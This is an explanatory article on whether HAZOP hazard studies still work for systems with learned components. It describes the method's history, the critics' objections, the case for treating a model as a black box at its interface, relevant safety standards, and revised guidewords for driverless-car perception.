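# Keeping HAZOP for systems with machine learning by treating the learned component as a black box

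## What is a HAZOP study, and why do learned components cause trouble for it?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a review in which a small team asks how each piece of a design could depart from what its designer intended, and what would follow. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s, and it is now routine in refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms. Engineers have since applied it to train protection, software and written procedures. The team produces a table of possible departures, with their causes, effects and existing safeguards, and a list of changes to make, ideally before the plant is built. The team mostly makes qualitative judgments about whether something could happen and whether it would matter, and leaves the few cases that need numbers to other methods.

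More and more of the systems that engineers want to study contain a component trained on data, such as a camera system that recognises pedestrians. Several authors argue that HAZOP does not work on such components. Most of their objections concern what HAZOP requires of a design, so the details of the procedure matter.

### From a phenol plant to an international standard

In the early 1960s the British chemical company ICI was building much larger plants than before, and some of them went badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, describes a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. ICI already had a technique for questioning management decisions, called critical examination. According to The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken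 Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, working on it three days a week for four months. Kletz, an ICI safety specialist, is sometimes wrongly credited with inventing HAZOP. Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968. An industry guide followed in 1977. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic engineering, issued a HAZOP standard in 2001 and revised it as *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

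ICI's engineers developed HAZOP with large continuous plants in mind, where the same material runs through the same pipes at a steady rate. Batch plants instead carry out a sequence of steps. Crawley writes that in the 1980s many teams studied batch plants as if they were continuous and missed some of the possible outcomes, because each step needed its own set of questions. HAZOP has therefore had to change before to suit a new kind of system.

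A good HAZOP study can find real hazards. During a 1984 study of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, a team saw that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud. The designers deepened the seal. Gas later blew out the seal of an off-the-shelf degasser on Deepwater Horizon, the rig lost in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Crawley thinks the Clyde team's findings could have reduced the damage there, though this is a practitioner's judgement in hindsight.

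### The team and the drawing

For a new chemical plant, the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, led by a chair who knows the method and is independent of the operator. The team includes the design engineer, the process engineer, the electrical and instrument engineers and, preferably, the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. Crawley says the chair should provoke discussion and never supply the answer, even when they recognise a fault from an earlier job. A good chair also watches for a raised eyebrow from a member who doubts what a colleague has just said. Because the work is tiring, the department advises half-day sessions for studies that run over several days.

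The team works from a drawing that shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. IEC requires an accurate and complete representation of the design before the study begins. The team then divides the system into parts, which practitioners call nodes. A node may be a length of pipe, a vessel, a pump with its pipework, or one step of a procedure. It must be small enough for the team to state adequately what it is for and how it should behave.

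That statement is the design intent. IEC defines it as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour" for the properties through which an item meets its requirements. For a pipe, it might give the liquid, the rate of flow, the temperature and the destination. The team takes the intent as given and compares everything afterwards with it. IEC places the check on whether the intent is the right one outside the study, and asks the leader only to make sure, before starting, that the stated intent is accurate.

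### Guidewords, deviations and the worksheet

To examine a node, the team combines a parameter, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level, with a guideword, a short prompt for one type of departure. The result is a deviation, a specific way the node could stray from its design intent. For example, "more" and "flow" give "high flow". The classical list has seven guidewords, and IEC adds four for timing and sequence.

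| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No forward flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher flow, pressure or temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow, pressure or temperature |
| As well as | The intent, plus something extra | Impurities in the liquid |
| Part of | Only some of the intent | One ingredient of a mixture missing |
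| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Liquid running backwards |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The wrong material in the pipe |
| Early, late | Wrong by the clock | A valve opening too soon or too late |
| Before, after | Wrong place in the sequence | Heating before filling |

Parameters and guidewords together form a grid. With four parameters and the seven classical guidewords, a node has 28 cells, and a plant with a hundred such nodes has 2,800. Some cells are meaningless ("reverse temperature"), and the study leader normally strikes those out in advance. According to IEC, the search is comprehensive only if the parameters cover every aspect of the design intent and the guidewords cover every possible deviation. If either list is incomplete, the study will have a gap that no step of the procedure would reveal. HAZOP also assumes that a problem can arise only where something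 deviates from its intent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson disputes it.

For each remaining cell, the team asks whether the deviation could happen, what would cause it, what it would lead to, and whether the operators would notice. The team then checks the existing safeguards. If the consequence and its likelihood together warrant action, the secretary records the problem and the name of the person who must deal with it. The team doesn't work out a solution, because the meeting is for finding problems. After the last guideword, the team marks the line as done on the drawing and moves on to the next. It finishes with broader prompts for the whole plant, such as start-up, shutdown, fire and toxicity.

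The New South Wales guidelines include a worked example, a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene from used engine-cleaning solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump sends the hot oil round to a reboiler, a heat exchanger that boils the kerosene for a distillation column. A temperature controller on the column opens or closes the furnace's gas valve so as to hold the column at its set temperature. For the hot-oil circuit and the deviation "low flow", the worksheet reads, in substance:

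| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow of hot oil | Circulation pump fails | Reboiler loses heat; temperature controller opens the gas valve further; furnace temperature rises | None | Install a flow sensor and alarm that shuts down the furnace | Instrument engineer |

When the pump fails, the danger comes from the temperature controller working as designed. The column cools, so the controller increases the gas supply, and the furnace burns harder with too little oil flowing through it to carry the heat away. Someone who looked at the pump alone might have noted only a loss of production. For other rows, the team recommended no change. For example, they found two causes of low flow in the pipe that feeds kerosene to the column, a failed pump and a jammed valve, and decided that the plant could cope with either.

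The hot-oil row was easy to write because everyone in the room knew what the oil flow should be, and because a pump can go wrong in only a few ways. HAZOP works less well when these conditions are weaker, as engineers knew long before they used learned components. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which proposes adapting the method to robots, warns of a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. It also warns that results are doubtful when the boundary of the study is vague or there are too many or too few guidewords. Crawley describes a water tank that collapsed on an offshore platform because water had collected in its vent line and sealed it. A HAZOP found the cause after the accident, but Crawley doubts that one would have found it beforehand.

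### What makes a component "learned"

Conventional software had already complicated HAZOP. The New South Wales Department of Planning suggests a separate study, sometimes called a CHAZOP, for a plant's computers if they are complex enough, because computers fail in their own ways. For example, one faulty input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. The team can still check a programmed controller against its requirements, however. If the gas valve must close above a certain temperature, an engineer can find the line of code that closes it and compare that line with the requirement.

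Nobody writes down the rule that a learned component uses to tell, for example, a pedestrian from a lamp post. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and power grids, describes supervised learning, the most common way of making a learned component. Developers collect many examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "pedestrian". A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as it can manage. The finished model then applies what it has learned to new photographs. The National Academies observe that the training examples serve as the component's specification, in place of the written functional specification that each component has in a conventional design.

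The National Academies describe two other ways to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. In both cases, the behaviour again comes from training, not from a document that states it.

The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. A pump stops delivering because a part has broken, worn out or blocked. A coded function does not wear out, and when it gives a wrong result, an engineer can usually trace the error to a line of code or a badly written requirement. A learned detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part is working and its code contains no mistake. The training examples may have included few people in that posture or light. The model may have learned a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training images that has nothing to do with people, and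 the National Academies want developers to test for this specifically. Or the scene may lie outside the range of the training data, in which case the error rate measured on familiar scenes is a poor guide.

### Five objections

Critics seldom raise all of these objections together, and some are criticising a related method rather than HAZOP. Chambers (2025), a researcher in the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes the broadest criticism. The conference presentation *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* argues that HAZOP and similar techniques, designed for deterministic systems, "fail to capture AI-specific risks". A disclaimer says the opinions are not necessarily HSE policy, and Chambers then adapts the older methods to a driverless factory vehicle. Qi and colleagues use stronger language,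 calling conventional HAZOP obsolete for systems with learned parts, but they propose a modified HAZOP to replace it. The case against conventional HAZOP rests largely on argument, as neither work reports a trial measuring how many hazards a team using it missed in a learned component.

The most basic complaint is that a learned component has no written design intent. A deviation is a departure from stated behaviour, so if the only specification is a set of examples, the team has no baseline for cases the examples leave out. Qi and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they try to divide a model into nodes, because engineers normally divide a system by the function of each part, and the inside of a model is hard to divide that way.

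A learned component's errors are also hard to enter in the worksheet's "cause" column, which is meant for events such as a pump failing. A learned component that is working properly still makes mistakes at some rate, because of what the National Academies call its "inherently statistical nature". In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the committee's chair, Pappas, contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent accuracy that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with the one error in a billion that safety engineers would like. Even at 97 per cent accuracy, the error rate is thirty million times higher than that.

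Inputs are also too numerous to list. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10^24,082 forms. For a household robot that obeys spoken or written requests, the inputs also include anything people might ask of it. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "non-enumerable risk space". The paper is about hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a related method that starts from a fixed list of functions. In one of its cases, a robot carrying hot soup makes an emergency stop to avoid a running child, and the stop throws the soup over the child.

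A fourth objection is that a HAZOP study can go out of date. The National Academies expect developers to collect new data and retrain a model when it meets situations it cannot handle. After each retraining, the plant contains a component that the HAZOP team never examined and that may make different errors. Chambers adds that risk can change even when the model does not, because the model's surroundings change (engineers call this concept drift), and that reassessment at set intervals or after set triggers can miss some of these changes.

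Finally, the guidewords may not fit a learned component's output. "More" and "less" suit a flow of oil, but a wrong label, a bad route or mistaken advice is not an error of quantity. Qi and colleagues call the existing guidewords "unproven for use in ML applications" and suspect the guidewords would miss some deviations, although they expect most to remain usable.

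## What is the case for keeping HAZOP and treating the model as a black box?

Engineers who want to keep HAZOP accept most of what the critics say about learned components, but they argue that a team can study hazards without knowing how a model reaches its answers. The team can treat the model as a black box and consider only what goes in, what comes out and what the rest of the system does with the output.

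In the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of a driverless train that uses a camera and a learned model to detect whether a doorway is clear. If the model misses a passenger, the door may close on them. If it detects a passenger who isn't there, the door stays open and the train leaves late. A pressure sensor in the door protects against the missed passenger, and a remote operator with an override can deal with the false alarm. Kästner identifies these hazards and safeguards without asking why the model would miss a passenger.

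### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Harm happens at the level of the whole system.
2. A model affects the world only through its outputs.
3. At any one interface, the ways an output can be wrong are few enough to list.
4. Engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate those wrong outputs.
5. So a team can identify the hazards without explaining why the model errs.

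The opening premise is close to a definition. A wrong label in a computer's memory can hurt someone only through something the system does, such as closing a door. Kästner makes the same distinction between a wrong prediction, which is a component's mistake, and a system failure, which happens in the real world, as when a passenger is trapped.

Engineers have to check that a model acts only through its outputs, because this depends on the system's design and isn't true by definition. "Output" has to include timing, since a late response can disrupt other components. A model that shares a processor with the braking software might delay the brakes even if all its answers are correct.

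Whether the wrong outputs are few enough to list depends on the interface. The door model gives one of two answers, so it has two possible errors. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes three errors for a road sign detector: the car misses a sign, registers one that isn't there, or puts a real one in the wrong place. Kästner's other running example is a model that suggests replies to emails. A suggested reply may be off topic, incomprehensible, misspelled, impolite, offensive, gender-biased, slow to arrive "or wrong in other ways", so the list is incomplete.

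The premise about tolerance is also empirical, and the case depends on it most. A team could list hazards without it. But if nobody knows why the model errs, nobody can be sure of preventing the errors, so the protection has to come from somewhere else. On the train it comes from a sensor that detects the passenger by touch. A car approaching a pedestrian at speed has no equivalent, because a contact sensor would detect the pedestrian too late. Kästner acknowledges the general difficulty that if another device could easily detect wrong predictions, the predictions might not be needed. Tolerance is therefore likely to be hardest to arrange where engineers most need a learned component.

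A team that relies on average accuracy can also misjudge how much model error its system can tolerate. Kästner imagines an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. Their safety then depends entirely on the other safeguards. Adding a second model may not help much, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

### How the argument meets the five objections

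| Objection | Reply | What the reply relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no written design intent | The system has one, such as "the train shall not trap people between the doors", and the team can work out from it what the model's output should be | Harm happens at system level |
| The "cause" column has no proper entry for a model's errors | Write "model wrong" and go on to the safeguards | The system can tolerate wrong outputs |
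| The inputs are too numerous to list | List the wrong outputs instead | The model acts only through its outputs, and the wrong ones are few |
| Retraining puts the study out of date | A retrained model with the same interface can be wrong only in the same ways | The wrong outputs are few and stay the same |
| The guidewords do not fit | Choose words that suit the output | The wrong outputs are few enough to list |

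The reply about inputs is the most convincing of these. The door model turns every camera image into "clear" or "not clear", so the team has two wrong answers to consider, however many images might produce them.

The reply is less complete on design intent. The train's requirement gives the team a baseline because people can usually agree on whether someone was standing in a doorway, though they may not agree on whether a suggested email is impolite. In *Planning for Mistakes*, the lecture slides that accompany Kästner's chapter, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) include a class exercise on the train doors (the slides omit the umlaut in Kästner's name). Students apply guidewords to the vision component, and the first question is what that component's specification is. Until somebody answers it, the students have no design intent against which to identify deviations. Treating the model as a black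 box lets the team specify the design intent at the model's interface instead of its interior, which is much easier, but somebody still has to write it.

The reply about retraining is partly right. The rows of the worksheet still apply, since the new model sends its output to the same door. But the team also judged whether the safeguards were adequate, and that judgement depended on how often the old model was wrong and for whom. A new version could do better on average but worse with wheelchair users, and the worksheet would not show that the risk had changed.

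### A weak version and a strong one

The argument for treating the model as a black box has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the team doesn't look inside the model while identifying hazards, but somebody looks for causes afterwards, for instance in the training data. In the strong version, nobody looks for causes inside the model at all. Its errors remain unexplained for as long as it is in service, and safety depends on testing, monitoring and independent safeguards.

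The weak version requires little more than a division of labour that HAZOP teams already practise. In the refinery example, the worksheet lists "circulation pump fails" as the cause of low oil flow, without listing causes for the pump failure. The team could see that the furnace would overheat without knowing which bearing would seize. Maintenance engineers can examine the bearings later, and on the weak version data scientists can do the same for the model.

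The strong version needs much more evidence. Somebody has to show, without looking inside the model, how often it errs, in what circumstances, and whether the safeguards fail in those same circumstances. Sometimes an engineer can use physics to answer the last question. Bad light can blind a camera but doesn't affect a pressure sensor, so the engineer can argue that the two are independent without examining the model. But if the safeguard is a second camera with a second model, an engineer who wants to know whether both models share a blind spot will end up asking what causes it.

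### Precedents from ordinary software

Engineers were applying HAZOP to computers from the outside long before they had learned components to worry about. The separate computer studies that the New South Wales guidelines suggest for chemical plants are one case. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York, among them John McDermid and David Pumfrey, adapted the method to software designs under the name SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Software has no pipes, so SHARD analysts examine the flows of data between its parts. They replace the process guidewords with five prompts:

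- **Omission:** the data never arrives.
- **Commission:** data arrives when none should.
- **Early:** the data arrives too soon.
- **Late:** the data arrives after the moment when it was needed.
- **Value:** the data arrives on time and is wrong.

These prompts describe what a component receives, so an analyst can use them without reading any code. They apply in the same way whether a programmer wrote the sending component or training produced it. The prompts are the best historical support for the claim that wrong outputs are few enough to list, although "value" includes a very wide range of errors when the data is a sentence or a route.

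A US study of an automated lane-centring system gives some idea of how long such a list can be. Hawkins reports in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that the analysts applied seven guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction", to each of 24 component functions, and that 113 of the 168 combinations were hazardous malfunctions. The analysts also used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands in a diagram of who controls what, and found more than 1,000 factors that could cause such commands. A team can work through 113 entries, but asking about causes made the list roughly nine times as long, which helps explain why a team would want to postpone that question.

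More recent work suggests that HAZOP can be extended to other kinds of system, with some effort. In *HAZOP Re-Examined*, Weli and Zee (2025) consider networks of small devices that take a sensor reading, process it locally and send it on, whereas earlier practice had developed around centralised equipment such as a programmable controller. They conclude that the principles of HAZOP still hold, but that analysts need to take more care over boundaries and interfaces, because the new devices depend on each other in hidden ways and an attacker can insert false data.

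All these precedents support the weak version. A team studying a programmable controller could ignore the code during the meeting because the code had a requirement to meet and an engineer could later check the program against it. SHARD analysts likewise record possible causes alongside effects. None of these methods was meant for a component that would remain a black box permanently.

### Who holds the view now

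The central idea, as Kästner states it, is that a designer should think of a model as an unreliable component that may err "for unknown reasons at unknown times", and should build a system in which those errors do no harm. The clearest application is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to the combinations of events that could produce it. In the tree for a trapped passenger, the harm occurs only if an operator has overridden the safety systems, or if the vision system and the pressure sensor have both failed.

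Kästner breaks the pressure sensor's failure down into smaller events, such as a broken sensor or a crash in the software that reads it. But Kästner recommends treating a wrong prediction as a basic event, which the analyst does not break down further, because engineers can speculate about a model's errors but can rarely attribute them precisely. They should instead design the system so that more things have to go wrong together, for example by adding a second pressure sensor.

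The example also shows that an analyst who ends a branch at "model wrong" misses design flaws that engineers could fix. Breaking down the sensor's failure revealed that a software crash could let the door close. Engineers can remove that danger entirely by making the door stay open whenever the software stops responding.

Kästner doesn't treat the model as a black box throughout. The chapter explains several common reasons for models' errors, on the grounds that knowing them helps engineers test and improve a model. It also extends the HAZOP guidewords to training data and the training process, where they prompt questions about wrong labels or too few examples. This is the weak version. In the 2025 lectures, Kaestner and Vasilescu come closer to the strong one. They write on a closing slide that models will eventually make mistakes and that the "reasons barely matter", but on an earlier slide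 they allow that engineers may look into the causes of a wrong prediction as far as they can.

HAZOP is a minor part of the course. Its slides are bonus material, and the learning goals list STPA and fault trees instead. This fits the argument, whose premises would justify a black-box analysis by almost any method. Those premises explain why a team could use HAZOP on a system with a learned component, but not why it should prefer HAZOP to the alternatives.

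One practical reason to keep HAZOP is that engineers already use it. In the York guidance, Hawkins names HAZOP and STPA as the two methods that developers of automated driving most commonly adopt. The main standard for electronic safety in cars suggests others, including brainstorming and checklists, but Hawkins reports that these have not proved particularly effective, mainly because a car meets so many different situations. The guidance is undated and its newest reference is from 2018, so it may describe older practice. Hawkins also says that success with HAZOP depends on how the team interprets the guidewords, and that little guidance exists on doing this for automated driving. Wide use therefore shows that teams find the method workable, but not that they identify the hazards with it.

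The National Academies supply evidence for both sides. Their 2025 committee found that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely, and concluded that designers must allow for perception systems that will never be perfect. The committee also treats a model's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Anyone defending the black-box approach would agree with these points.

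But the committee thinks a tolerant system is not enough. It found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and it wants developers to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions in which they will be used. It also wants tools that show engineers which parts of an image led to an answer, so that they can catch a model relying on the wrong thing. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Engineers can find some such faults without looking inside the model, by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes, but they must first suspect the background.

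### What the standards allow

An engineer who leaves a model unexplained may have to justify that decision to a safety assessor, who will consult the standards on functional safety. This part of engineering deals with equipment meant to bring a plant to a safe state and keep it there. The alarm that shuts down the refinery's furnace when the oil stops flowing is an example, and engineers call its task a safety function.

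ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in such equipment, TR 5469, in 2024, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers guidance and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. For Class II, engineers must add further methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. ISO and IEC then ask how close the AI comes to the safety function:

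| Usage level | Role of the AI | Position if the model is in Class III |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Works inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without them (A2) | No sufficient method known |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety-related system, with the same distinction | No sufficient method known |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No sufficient method known |
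| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated and constrained it | Existing safety standards apply |

Level D amounts to the strong version of the argument with a condition. Engineers may leave even a Class III model unexplained, as long as something else performs the safety function and the model cannot interfere with it. Kaestner and Vasilescu similarly advise designers to ask whether they can "demote" a learned component from a critical task to a less critical one.

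A recent design for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows how this works and how hard the condition is to meet. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) use one model to estimate the size of a leak and another to forecast where the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast and can act on it early. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional system shuts everything down, whatever the models predict. The designers therefore assign the AI to level D.

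That label is open to dispute. One ISO and IEC example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a plant calls on its safety system, and the hydrogen forecast is meant to let operators avoid an emergency shutdown. A falsely reassuring forecast could instead lead to one if operators waited while the leak grew. The shutdown system should still work in that case, but it uses the same sensors as the AI, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

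Level D may be unattainable for many learned components. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller might not handle images reliably, which rules out the obvious independent safeguard for a pedestrian detector. ISO and IEC concede that a technical supervisor for the AI isn't always feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex. They add that a human supervisor can create new risks, such as when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly and takes over.

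Outside level D, the Bureau of Indian Standards text points towards examining the model's internals. Engineers are to look for sources of data drift, a change in the inputs that makes a model less accurate, as part of the risk analysis, and to analyse the causes of any unsafe output carefully. ISO and IEC also caution that a vague specification can undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety, which raises again the critics' complaint about design intent.

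ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in cars. ISO frames the problem as a defender of HAZOP would, as the risk of unsafe behaviour "at the vehicle level" from errors in AI components. According to Hawkins, the main requirements are that developers must take sufficient measures against these errors and must report the model's known weaknesses to the people responsible for the whole vehicle, so that those people can compensate. The measures may be architectural (such as a safeguard elsewhere in the car), part of the model's development, or both.

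Some of the other requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 are incompatible with always treating the model as a black box. Developers must analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of the elements inside it. They must also examine their datasets for shortcomings and trace the root causes. In Hawkins's example, developers doing this find that the training images include too few scenes of heavy rain, and they add synthetic ones. From a list of wrong outputs, they would have learned that the car might miss a sign, but nothing about rain. ISO/PAS 8800 thus supports the weak version, in which developers must analyse the outputs and examine the interior when they can.

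The successors to both documents are unfinished. ISO and IEC are turning the guidance in TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to the project entry from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will cover the use of conventional safety functions to keep a system with AI safe, the arrangement the black-box argument most depends on. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give example applications and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO registered the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series in 2026. That part will define vocabulary and concepts, and its stated scope still focuses on vehicle-level behaviour.

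## How is guideword analysis carried out at the model's interface?

A team running a black-box HAZOP has to decide where in the system to apply the guidewords and which guidewords suit a model's output. Molloy and McDermid (2022) address this for driverless cars in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They adapt HAZOP to perception, the part of a car that turns sensor readings into a description of the road. McDermid had also worked on SHARD, the software version of HAZOP.

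Other engineers had noticed the need earlier. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the HAZOP standard has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* reports a proposal for five perception keywords: "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". Qi and colleagues published their modified HAZOP in June 2022, two months before Molloy and McDermid, but they also tried to divide the model itself into parts. Molloy and McDermid's method is closer to the black-box approach because its guidewords apply only to the output that perception sends to the rest of the car.

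### Where the team applies the guidewords

Molloy and McDermid divide a driverless car into four elements: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) do the sensing. Software, much of it learned, interprets the readings and maintains a "world model", a running record of the lanes, the other road users and their movements. Planning software uses that record to choose a speed and direction, and the brakes, throttle and steering carry out the choice.

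They treat the sense and understand stages as one block, and apply the guidewords where that block passes its world model to the decide stage. The planning software has nothing else to check the world model against, so it has to treat it as true. If a pedestrian is missing from the world model, even fault-free planning software will drive on, much as the refinery's temperature controller kept adding gas.

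Molloy and McDermid say a car is in a hazardous internal system state when its record of its surroundings, or of its own condition, "differs significantly from the real world". They specify "significantly" because the record is never exact. Sensors have limited resolution, and signals and processing take time, so the record is always slightly out of date.

In one of their examples, a Tesla's screen showed a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. They think this was unlikely to be dangerous, because the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. Another Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light, which could matter more because a driver behind might run into the car if it slowed down for the light. To judge an error, the team therefore has to know not only the model's output but also what the rest of the car does with it, and on what kind of road.

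Molloy and McDermid assume an existing hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and use the guidewords to find perception errors that could cause the hazards it identified. If that analysis missed a hazard, the perception study may well miss it too.

They considered two alternatives to HAZOP, STPA and SHARD. They see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle, but they think of perception as a flow of information, which HAZOP suits better. SHARD deals with flows, but in their view it assumes simple ones, such as a single number, whereas a camera image is complex. So they revised the original HAZOP guidewords.

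### The ten revised guidewords

| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses something relevant | A pedestrian partly hidden behind another |
| More | Reports more things than are relevant | Joins in the concrete reported as taxiway lines |
| Less | Reports fewer things than are relevant | Three pedestrians reported in a group of five |
| As well as | Reports something that isn't there | A cloud reported as a truck |
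| Part of | Leaves out something that is there | Part of the road not reported as drivable |
| Other than | Puts something in the wrong class | The moon reported as a traffic light |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking away reported as approaching |
| Early | Reports something sooner than safe behaviour needs | A car brakes for something still far off |
| Late | Reports something too late for safe behaviour | A car brakes after it could have stopped in time |
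| Intermittent | Reports something in some images and not in others, or keeps changing its class | A pedestrian who is by turns a vehicle and a bicycle |

Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" because the planning software depends on what is on the road, not on the order in which the sensors detected it. They kept "reverse" but changed its meaning, since data doesn't flow backwards from the computer to the camera. They added "intermittent" because real perception systems often detect an object, lose it and detect it again.

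Some of the ten guidewords overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe things the system has missed, and Molloy and McDermid say that experience might justify merging several guidewords into "false positive" and "false negative". SHARD's five prompts already cover most of the ten. For instance, a wrong class or a wrong sign is an error of value. Only "intermittent" has no obvious equivalent in SHARD.

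### From a scenario to a row

Before using the guidewords, the team writes a scenario for one driving function. Molloy and McDermid's main radar example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The scenario covers motorways, A roads (Britain's main roads other than motorways) and urban streets. It begins when an object the car must not drive over appears ahead. The function succeeds if the car adjusts its speed and distance appropriately, and fails if the car hits the object or leaves the road.

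The team then lists the information that the function needs. Cruise control uses four numbers: the relative velocity of the vehicle ahead, the distance to it, and the car's own speed and acceleration. Molloy and McDermid apply five guidewords ("more", "less", "not", "intermittent" and "reverse") to each number and ask what would happen on each type of road. They chose radar to show that the guidewords also work for sensors other than cameras. The rows would be the same whether or not the radar's software contained a learned component, because they describe only the four numbers.

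Three of the rows read, in substance:

| Parameter and guideword | Deviation | What the car does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative velocity: more | Radar system reports a higher relative velocity than the real one | Leaves a larger gap | Motorway: another vehicle cuts into the gap. A road: traffic builds up behind and drivers overtake in frustration. Urban: traffic builds up behind |
| Distance: more | Radar system reports the vehicle ahead as further away than it is | Accepts a higher relative velocity | All roads: the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead |
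| Distance: reverse | Radar system reports a negative distance, as if the vehicle ahead were behind | Speeds up when it should slow down, and the other way round | All roads: erratic driving that confuses other drivers, and possibly a collision |

In the relative-velocity row, the car is too cautious, and the risk comes from how other people react to it. From this row, Molloy and McDermid derive the simple requirement that the reported value must be correct to within some error, which vehicle regulations will often specify. An overstated distance is more serious, because the planning software works with a gap larger than the real one and lets the car close in too fast.

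The value in the "reverse" row is physically impossible, because a forward-facing radar can't detect a vehicle behind it. The software should be required to detect and reject such values. This requirement is worth stating even if it seems obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

The full worksheet also has a column for causes, whose entries barely change from row to row, and one for derived safety requirements, which are demands on the design that would make a deviation rarer or less harmful. Some of these requirements concern the inside of the model. Molloy and McDermid expect that a study might lead developers to change a model's structure, its training data or its loss function, the formula that scores its mistakes during training. They also recommend waiting to do the study until the designers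 have chosen the sensors and the type of model. The team can fill in a row without looking inside the model, but somebody may have to look inside it to meet the requirement, as in the weak version of the argument.

The quality of the rows depends on the reasoning of the people who fill them in. In an appendix on automatic emergency braking, Molloy and McDermid write that an overstated distance would make the car brake too early. Two tables later they list an overstated distance as a cause of braking too late, which is correct. A team that checked the tables against each other would find the mistake.

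### Sixty cases instead of countless inputs

Four parameters, five guidewords and three types of road give 60 cases, however many radar echoes are possible. Heavy rain, a steel bridge or an oddly shaped lorry may produce echoes that no engineer has recorded, but those echoes can affect the cruise control only by changing one or more of the four parameters.

For a single number, logic alone nearly guarantees that the list of errors is complete. At any moment the number is correct, too high, too low or missing, and "more", "less" and "not" cover the three ways of being wrong. "Reverse" has its own row because the car responds differently to it, and "intermittent" covers values that come and go. "Late" isn't one of the five guidewords, but a late value is usually also wrong. If a gap is closing at 10 metres per second, a distance that arrives half a second late is 5 metres too long, so it belongs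 under "more".

This answers the objection about inputs, though a little less neatly for cameras, because a scene isn't a single number. For a function that uses a camera to keep the car in the centre of its lane, Molloy and McDermid need six parameters, such as the drivable area and the lane's curvature, and they choose different guidewords for each. This gives 26 deviations and 78 cases, which a team could still work through.

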